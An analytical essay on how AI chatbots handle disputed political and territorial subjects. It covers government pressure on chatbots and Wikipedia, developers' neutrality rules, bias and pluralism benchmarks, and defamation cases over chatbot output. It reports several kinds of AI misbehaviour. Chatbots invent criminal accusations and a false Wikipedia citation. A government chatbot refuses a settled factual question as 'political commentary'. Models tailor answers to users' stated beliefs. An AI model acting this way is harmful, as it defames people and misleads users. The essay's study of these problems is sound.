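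Gemini had attributed the judgment to experts, as a Wikipedia editor would, but the minister still objected. His complaint about inconsistency was fairer, because an even-handed chatbot would treat both leaders' critics the same way.

On 1 March 2024 the ministry advised companies to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models in India. It dropped that requirement two weeks later, after startups and investors protested. That month Google also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about India's election, but it had announced plans for such limits in December 2023, before the dispute over Modi.

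In the United States, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 after a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey, a Republican, argued that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting their chatbots as neutral. He demanded internal documents and suggested that the companies could lose their protection from lawsuits over online content. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

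Bailey was right that such a ranking is an opinion and that a chatbot shouldn't present it as fact. But American law strongly protects opinions, and an official who investigates a company for ranking his party's president last is pressing it to rank that president higher. Even an investigation that ends without action takes up a company's time and brings legal fees, and the company can avoid both in future by having its chatbot decline such questions.

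### America.gov

A government that runs its own chatbot doesn't need to persuade a company to give particular answers. Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the White House's design office built it and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and takes its answers from about 29,000 government websites.

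On the first day, the chatbot told people that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. Democratic politicians shared its answers with delight. In an answer about the Pentagon, the chatbot used the name "Department of Defense", although Trump prefers "Department of War".

The chatbot then stopped answering some of these questions. When it was asked about election fraud again on 30 September, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The Associated Press, which Stan cites, noticed refusals earlier, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. On 30 September the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst in American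 history.

The change in the answers is well documented, but its cause isn't. The White House didn't say whether anyone had altered the settings, only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Somebody probably added a standing instruction to avoid political questions, since the refusal reads like a written rule. But the change could have another cause, because the site uses two models and either could answer differently from one attempt to the next.

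Even if officials did add an instruction, that wouldn't show that they wanted to protect Trump. A site that helps people with passports and benefits has an ordinary reason to stay out of politics, and the inflation answer suggests that nobody had told the chatbot to agree with the president. But the result of the 2020 election is a matter of official record, and by treating it as "political commentary", the chatbot at least implied that it was a matter of opinion.

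Officials could also change the chatbot's answers by editing the websites it reads, much as they renamed the Gulf of Mexico in the federal register of place names. The chatbot could then cite an official page for every sentence and still give only the government's side of a dispute.

### Pressure on Wikipedia

A government that gets a Wikipedia article changed may also change the answers of many chatbots, because developers train models on Wikipedia and chatbots look things up in it. In April 2025, Ed Martin, then the top federal prosecutor in Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation questioning its tax-exempt status and accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. He warned that AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, and that this could pass manipulated material on to the American public.

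In April 2022 a Moscow court fined the Wikimedia Foundation 5 million roubles for refusing to remove what the authorities called false information about the war in Ukraine, including an article on the Bucha massacre. The Foundation appealed, arguing that the articles were well sourced and that Russia had no jurisdiction over it. Further fines followed, but the articles stayed up. Ruwiki, the altered copy of Russian Wikipedia, gives the government a way around this because its editors follow Russian law without being fined.

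Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles that described links between the Turkish state and jihadist groups in Syria. The government called the articles a smear campaign. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to delete the passages, and Turkey restored access in January 2020 after its Constitutional Court ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression.

India's best-known case began in July 2024, when a private news agency, Asian News International (ANI), sued the Wikimedia Foundation for defamation in the Delhi High Court. Wikipedia's article on ANI said that critics had accused the agency of acting as a propaganda tool for the Indian government. ANI asked for 20 million rupees in damages and the removal of the passage. The Foundation replied that volunteers had written the article from published sources and that it doesn't control what they write.

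The court ordered the Foundation to disclose details of three people who had edited the article. When the Foundation delayed, a judge warned that he would ask the government to block Wikipedia in India. The Foundation later agreed to pass legal papers to the editors and give the court their details under seal. The court also ordered it to take down a separate Wikipedia article about the lawsuit, and in October 2024 the Foundation did so worldwide.

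In April 2025, India's Supreme Court set aside the High Court's order to remove the disputed statements about ANI because the wording was too broad, though it left ANI free to ask for a narrower order. In May it set aside the High Court's order against the article about the lawsuit, saying that courts should be open to public debate and criticism. The government was not a party to the case, but in November 2024 it had sent Wikipedia a notice citing complaints of bias and asking why it should not treat the site as a publisher, which would make the site legally responsible for its articles.

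Identifying an encyclopedia's editors can affect what it covers even if no existing article changes, because volunteers who fear arrest may stop writing about their governments. Saudi Arabia arrested two administrators of Arabic Wikipedia in 2020, and human rights groups say their prison sentences were partly for their editing. Governments may also have supporters among the editors. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven members of a mainland Chinese group and removed the powers of twelve administrators, citing a risk that outsiders had infiltrated its systems.

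Members of the US Congress have also asked for information about editors. In August 2025 the Republican representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace began an inquiry into organised efforts to put biased material on Wikipedia, especially about Israel. They asked the Foundation for records on editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined, including information that could identify them. In October Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, sent questions about left-wing bias and criticised the Perennial Sources list for rating liberal outlets above conservative ones.

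The two inquiries address real problems. Wikipedia's arbitrators had banned people for coordinated editing, and researchers have measured a lean in the news outlets that editors cite. Congress can investigate whether foreign governments are manipulating a site that Americans rely on. But it doesn't need volunteers' names to find out whether the site's safeguards work, and a senator who questions how editors rate particular newspapers comes close to telling them which to trust. The Foundation answered that volunteers decide Wikipedia's content under public policies that require neutrality and reliable sources.

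## Developers' rules and answers that present several views

AI developers also publish policies on disputed subjects. Company staff write them, sometimes with suggestions from the public, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The companies use these policies to train and test their models.

### What the documents require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own instructions to a model first, then those of companies that build products on the model, then the user's. Its main rule for disputed subjects is "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, a model should rely on evidence. Where people hold several views, it should describe the significant ones fairly, attribute them where appropriate, explain how much support each has and give each space accordingly. This is very close to Wikipedia's idea of due weight. The rule is only a default.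 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among those that users can override, so someone who wants only Ukraine's case for Crimea can ask for it.

Under the *Model Spec*, what counts as objective can depend on context. On a topic that spans several cultures, a model should answer from an international perspective without picking sides. If the conversation implies a particular culture, the model should default to mainstream perspectives consistent with human rights and international law, and include significant local views. By that standard, a model shouldn't answer a Russian speaker's question about Crimea with just "Russia", but it should explain why most Russians would give that answer.

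An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for disputed subjects because people often build one side's account into a question. If someone asks why Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, a model that only lists possible motives accepts the Kremlin's account.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be fair, and that people across the political spectrum should see it as fair. By default, Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should also try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical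 or moral consensus".

That last rule depends on whose consensus counts, which the passage doesn't specify. Wikipedia's editors disagreed on the same question over "Gaza genocide". Depending on the answer, a model could reasonably treat that classification as nearly settled or far from settled.

Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its balanced answers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a service that produces one-sided arguments for debate practice. Their document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

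In its public overview of the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. xAI publishes many of Grok's standing instructions. A version from July 2025 told Grok to research controversial questions using sources from all sides, but to assume that opinions in the media were biased. Wikipedia's editors would assume the opposite about established news outlets, so they and Grok could both aim for balance and still produce very different articles.

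All four companies want their models to present several views on at least some subjects, but they differ over when to do so. OpenAI's rule depends on how much support each view has, Anthropic's on whether there is a consensus, and Google's on whether the topic is subjective. Crimea would qualify under any of these rules. The Mejlis, the Crimean Tatar body that Russia banned as extremist, is a harder case because a developer could see the ban as one view among several or as a government's pretext for silencing its critics.

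### How developers test for political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in ChatGPT. The test used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored ChatGPT's answers for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side, escalating the user's political language, dismissing the user's view and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, which keeps that figure low.

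A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that the company never defines "bias". A list of specific faults is arguably more useful than a definition, because a grader can check for each one. But the grader still has to identify which topics are contested before it can mark an answer as one-sided.

Anthropic took a different approach in November 2025. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. For example, one prompt might ask why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republican approach is. A model passes if it helps equally well both times. Fortune (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* report these scores:

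| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check its grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers to 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such evasion counts as unfair.

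Scores also depend on the test. Grok 4 scored 96% on this test, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53% in a 2026 study of how even-handedly models treat political requests. A model can also score highly without presenting both sides in each answer. When Anthropic separately counted how often models acknowledged opposing views, Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28% of its answers.

The Decoder argues that Anthropic is aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. It cites training that rewards statements about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". Anthropic published its test four months after President Trump's order against "woke AI", which is consistent with that argument but doesn't establish a motive. Both companies' tests deal mainly with American politics, so a model could do well on them and still favour one claimant to the Spratly Islands.

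### Three ways to be pluralistic

"Presenting several views" can mean quite different things. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

- Overton pluralism. A single answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism. The model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has chosen.
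- Distributional pluralism. Over many answers, the model expresses each view as often as people in a given population hold it.

In an invented example, Ostria controls the Corvan Islands, which Velland and Northmark also claim. If a user asked who owns the islands, an Overton-pluralistic answer would explain all three claims, and perhaps add that some islanders want independence. A steerable model, if a user asked for Velland's case, would argue it as well as a Vellish diplomat could. A distributional model would name one owner in each answer. If 70% of the population thought the islands were Ostrian, it would answer "Ostria" about 70% of the time.

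Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional aim as:

P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_people(answer | question, group)

The left side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, and the right side is the share of people in a chosen group who would give it. Someone has to decide who is in that group and how much each person counts. Suppose 95% of Ostrians and 10% of Vellish people think the islands are Ostrian. If Ostria has four times Velland's population, the combined share is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. If both countries count equally, it is 52.5%. A developer could therefore make the model answer "Ostria" most of the time or only about half the time by changing how it weights the two countries.

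A good match to the overall population can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped these percentages would still match the overall figure of 50% but would misrepresent both groups.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion poll but suits a question about territory badly, because each user sees only one answer and can't tell that other people got a different one. Steerable pluralism works well when a user knows they have asked for one side, and Anthropic's paired prompts mostly test this. Someone who wants to understand the dispute needs Overton pluralism, which the developers' rules on contested subjects also mostly describe.

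### How many views models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured whether people felt that a model's answer represented their view. Their sample of 1,209 Americans matched the country's population by age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as climate policy, religion and work, then read eight models' answers to the same questions and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each one represented their view. Participants also voted on whether they agreed with each other's statements.

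The researchers used those votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions, and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. For each question:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that represented only support for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. About 61% favoured stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position, so the same answer would score about 0.66.

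The eight models scored 0.39 on average, ranging from 0.350 for Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. The weighted average was 0.48. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically clear. Even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers represented it, the score was only 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight answers.

Models scored lower on the 15 questions about American political controversies, so a good overall score doesn't show that a model handles politics well. On these questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 0.358, and DeepSeek V3 scored lowest, at 0.219.

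With 1,209 people answering three questions each, about 60 people rated the answers to each question. If 5% of them held a viewpoint, that would be only about three people, and their average rating could easily be a fluke. People may also give low ratings to an answer that mentions their view in a single sentence, so a fair summary might look like an omission. The newest models tested came out in spring 2025, and current models may score quite differently.

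Surveying people about every new model would be expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. Rankings based on its predictions mostly matched those based on people's ratings (a correlation of 0.88). But on the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was 0.329 based on Gemini's predictions, compared with 0.226 based on the participants' ratings. The difference would have moved Claude from seventh place to second.

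A neutral answer doesn't necessarily present several views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that coverage scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. This may be because a vague answer can avoid offending anyone while leaving most people feeling ignored.

Developers can probably use training to make answers cover more perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained to do this did better than one that was only told to. It also did better than Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several specialised models. However, software did the scoring, and models are not very good at counting viewpoints. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), they tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text. They also misread sentences that concede a point to the other side, which are common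 in balanced writing.

### Giving a model Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Developers' rules are short. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed policy would help, using Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to classify 300 passages, half of them biased and half made neutral by Wikipedia's editors. Some prompts included the policy, and some included ten examples from the same topic.

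The best combination of model and prompt was 64% accurate, and the average was 58%, not much better than guessing. Neither the policy nor the examples clearly affected accuracy. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium labelled too many neutral.

The models relied heavily on emotive words when judging passages. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for opposing armed guards in schools. GPT-4 said the passage stated an opinion as fact, although the passage only reported what the advertisement said. A model that makes this mistake when describing a disputed subject may remove the attribution that Wikipedia's policy requires.

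Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages under several sets of instructions. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, even though some prompts told it to change only what was necessary. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them.

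Some of GPT-4's additional changes were improvements. An article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything more confident. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat", which avoids endorsing the clinic, although Wikipedia's editors are wary of the word "claims".

When 147 Americans compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent, which may have influenced how neutral they thought it was. The participants probably resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, so the result could mean that editors are too cautious, or that readers mistake fluent writing for neutral writing.

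The 64% figure is a poor guide to current models because the study tested GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, and a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. The study also tested only biased wording and didn't ask the models to judge how much space each view deserves.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

An Overton-pluralistic answer should include all reasonable views, so someone has to define "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues, whose definition Poole-Dayan and colleagues use, count a view as reasonable if either there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

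The second condition depends on which population is surveyed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed Americans to find their viewpoints. If researchers surveyed Americans about Crimea, they might miss a view that is common in Simferopol but rare in Ohio, and a model's score would not fall for leaving it out. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. None compared the range of views between countries or between groups within one, so none measured whether a model's answer about a territory covers what people in each claimant country believe.

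They also argue that coverage is not enough, because a model can raise it by listing more and more views, including ones that nobody holds. They therefore pair it with a second measure:

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose researchers find four views on the Corvan Islands: the three national claims and independence. A model presents Ostria's claim, Velland's claim and a made-up proposal for UN rule. It presents two of the four views the researchers found, so its coverage is 0.5. Two of the three views it presents are among those four, so its validity is about 0.67.

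Both measures depend on how researchers count views. If they split Ostria's claim into a historical argument and a legal one, there are five views, and an answer that explains both arguments gets credit for two. Weighting views by popularity avoids part of this problem, but then the larger country's view counts for more.

One safeguard is to ask a view's supporters whether the model has described it properly, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did. According to Fortune, Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which a person passes by describing opponents' views so well that the opponents would accept the description as their own. Supporters are good judges of whether a summary is fair to them, but their approval doesn't show that their view is true.

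### False balance

False balance means presenting a well-established fact and its denial as though they had similar support. It misleads people even when every sentence is accurate. The sentence "Ukraine says that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, while Russia says that the killings were staged" reports both governments correctly, but readers who know nothing else about the killings will conclude that nobody has found out what happened.

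This mistake is easy to make because a false story can meet the definition of a reasonable view just by being popular. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by choosing questions that facts can't settle, such as how to weigh gun rights against public safety. Disputes about people, places and organisations usually mix facts with values and law, so a model can't sort whole topics into "settled" and "open".

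A model can instead assess each claim separately. On Bucha, it should state as fact that Russian troops killed civilians, then report that Russia denies this and explain how the evidence contradicts the denial. OpenAI's requirement to explain how much support each view has also helps, as long as "support" means evidence and not just how many people hold the view.

Developers could overcorrect for false balance. Their models may then treat an open dispute as settled because most of their sources agree, or because one side's supporters include cranks. Early in the Kyiv naming dispute, for example, a model that followed most English-language publishers could have called the official spelling an error. No formula separates settled questions from open ones, but an answer that includes its evidence at least gives readers a chance to notice a mistake.

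### Long answers

Presenting several views makes an answer longer. Six governments claim the Spratly Islands, and a paragraph on each claim would be tiresome for a reader who only wanted to know where the islands are. Post-training already seems to push models towards longer answers that cover more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 study, found that post-training shifts models towards longer answers that combine information from several of the answers they would have given before it.

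The coverage score has no penalty for length, so a developer who trained a model to maximise it might get long answers to every question. Longer answers are also more likely to contain fabricated claims. A sensible compromise is to say in two sentences who controls a place and who else claims it, and give the arguments only if the user asks. A map label or a one-word reply from a voice assistant has no room for this, so the developer has to choose a name and can at best make the alternatives easy to find.

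### Telling each nation what it already believes

A model that adapts to its users could end up agreeing with all of them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of opinions in real online discussions. The models covered fewer of those opinions after a user revealed their own belief. People who already have a firm opinion about a territory may most need to hear about the other side, but they would therefore tend to hear less about it.

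A distributional model that matched opinion country by country would tell nearly all Ostrian users that the islands were Ostrian and nearly all Vellish users that the islands were Vellish, like an online map that changes its borders with the viewer's location. Steerable pluralism has the same effect if the developer infers the perspective from the user's language or location. Users who choose the perspective themselves at least know that they are reading one side's case.

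The *Model Spec*'s allowance for cultural context could also cause this problem, though its conditions about human rights and international law set some limits. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that what people consider appropriate on political and religious subjects may vary between regions and cultures. Adapting an answer's tone or examples to local readers does little harm, but leaving out a rival claim because they would dislike it is much harder to defend.

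A model can avoid the problem by stating who claims what. "Ostria governs the Corvan Islands, which Velland and Northmark also claim" is true in all three countries, so a model could give that answer to everyone. Ostrians might dislike the second half, but they couldn't call it false. If the model also cites its sources, a reader who doubts that Velland claims the islands can check the Vellish government's statement.

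A model that shows sources or attributes views still has to judge which sources to show and whom to attribute each view to. "Russia considers Crimea part of its territory", "the Kremlin considers Crimea part of its territory" and "many Crimeans consider themselves Russian" describe overlapping opinions. The first attributes the view to a whole country, the second suggests that only its rulers care, and the third depends on surveys taken under occupation.

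## Competing claims to the final say

Somebody has to decide which opinions a model attributes, what it states as fact and which names it uses. The people and organisations it describes have a claim to decide, as do governments, scholars, developers, users and the wider public. Most of these claims are strong for one part of a description, such as a name or a legal status, and weak for the rest.

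### The subject's own word

People know things about themselves that outsiders don't, and a bad description hurts them most. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice makes listeners believe someone less. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which women endured long before it had a name. A language model can repeat both wrongs if it learned about a minority mostly from what outsiders wrote.

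Some institutions already defer to self-identification. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, indigenous peoples have the right to determine their own identity or membership. English Wikipedia's editors generally follow a living person's most recent account of their own gender.

But a right to say who you are doesn't extend to what you have done. A fraudster would call himself a financier, and few armed groups call themselves terrorists. Members of a group may also disagree about who speaks for it. The law gives subjects a chance to challenge false statements, which is narrower than the final say.

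### Suing over a false answer

Defamation law lets people sue anyone who communicates to others a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. In the United States, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Courts are working out how these rules apply when software writes the statement.

Defamation claims over chatbot output depend partly on whether a reasonable reader would believe the chatbot. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the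 accusation. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone malicious. He also admitted he had suffered no losses. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much, but points out that if disclaimers are a sufficient defence, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

Google has made the same argument about AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The legal news service Mealey's reports in *Google* (2026) that the company told a federal judge in Illinois that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact.

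The argument has not ended a lawsuit against Google by Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He sued in October 2025 over 22 statements by Google's AI, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams 2026). The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas the Delaware judge didn't yet know which disclaimers users had seen. Starbuck says he sent Google's lawyers two warnings before the 22 statements appeared, which could help him prove malice.

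Adams has not found Google liable. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Adams accepted for now even the statements by Google's AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. This evidence may not hold up, because a chatbot that invents criminal convictions is also an unreliable source on its own design.

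A private business with measurable losses has an easier task in a defamation suit. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that a customer then cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of financial harm and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether the summary was defamatory.

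Another case shows that naming a source doesn't make an answer reliable. James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A judge let part of his defamation suit proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

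Companies have traditionally faced less legal risk when they only pass on other people's words. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law doesn't protect text that a company's AI generates. In May 2026, a Munich court reached a similar result under German law when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishers to scams. According to Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court reasoned that the AI Overview was Google's own content and that it made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google said it would appeal.

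### Correction under European data protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority.

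The complaint relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. It requires organisations that handle personal data to keep that data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors promptly. For someone like Holmen, this duty has an advantage over defamation law, because he doesn't have to prove that anybody else saw the answer or that it cost him money.

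Fixing the error is harder, because a model has no entry on Holmen that an engineer could correct. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT is less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web. Ireland's data protection authority has since taken the lead on the case. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page.

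Neither law does much about selection and emphasis. Suppose a chatbot describes a politician in ten true sentences about an old scandal and one about thirty years in office. The politician may have good reason to call the answer unfair, but it contains no false statement for a court to correct. Some American courts partly address this by accepting claims for defamation by implication, where someone arranges true facts to suggest a false one. Since 2014, Europeans have also been able to ask search engines to remove some links to accurate but outdated information about them, unless the public interest outweighs their privacy. This doesn't give anyone a right to a balanced account.

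A settlement can give a complainant wider influence than a judgment. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he dropped the case under an August 2025 settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. His complaint was about a false claim, but the settlement gave him some influence over how Meta's AI treats politics in general.

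### States and scholars

Governments have their best claim on questions of legal status, because their decisions help to create it. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim argued in 1905 that a state gains that status in international law only when other states recognise it. If he was right, a government's position on Kosovo helps determine whether Kosovo is a state in international law. Under the 1933 Montevideo Convention, by contrast, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition, though even on that view it isn't a software company's role to recognise countries.

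The problem with letting governments decide is that they are usually parties to the dispute. The General Assembly can't bind its members on sovereignty, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Peoples without a state have no vote in either body. Governments also use whatever power they have over descriptions to protect themselves, as China does with its content rules.

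Wikipedia's editors defer to scholars and other reliable sources on matters of fact. This is a good general rule, since historians publish evidence that their opponents can check, and foreign ministries seldom do. However, Max Weber argued in a 1917 lecture that scholarship can establish facts and trace the consequences of a choice but can't tell people what to value. A historian who finds out who fired on a crowd has no special authority on whether the cause was just. Fricker's work suggests that the rule also disadvantages people with little access to universities and publishers, because few reliable sources present their views.

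### Developers and users

Developers can appeal to editorial freedom. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In 2024 a majority of the justices reasoned that social media companies make similarly protected choices when they decide what appears in people's feeds. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that free speech protections should cover AI output too. If they are right, a government can't order a company to call an organisation "militant" instead of "terrorist".

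The Munich court denied AI Overviews free speech protection because an algorithm produces them, according to Security Management. It still held Google responsible for them, so Google has an editor's liability but not the freedom that usually comes with it. A company that wants both a newspaper's freedom and a disclaimer that excuses every error is asking for freedom without liability, whereas newspapers can choose their subjects and opinions because they also answer for their facts.

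Even a strong legal right to decide doesn't make a developer the best judge. A handful of companies supply most of the world's chatbots, and their staff have no particular knowledge of disputed places such as the Golan Heights. OpenAI itself says in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

One of OpenAI's approaches is to let users customise their chatbots, since no single set of behaviours suits everybody. Adults choose their own newspapers, so perhaps they should also choose their model's outlook. Customisation works for length, tone and even place names, but a chatbot's answers also affect people other than the user. Holmen, for example, has an interest in what ChatGPT tells his neighbours, whatever settings they choose. Users also struggle to correct answers on subjects they don't know, and models already tend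 to give a narrower range of views once a user reveals a belief.

### Asking the public

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People may accept a result they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to build such a procedure.

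The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

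Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B:

| Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
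|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 80% | 0.475 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.640 |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.765 |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but the one that splits the groups scores lower. Only the third would have made the final list, because the cutoff was about 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own set of principles, or constitution, at the time.

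Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did as well as the other on language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious subjects positively where a model might otherwise refuse. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the public's input.

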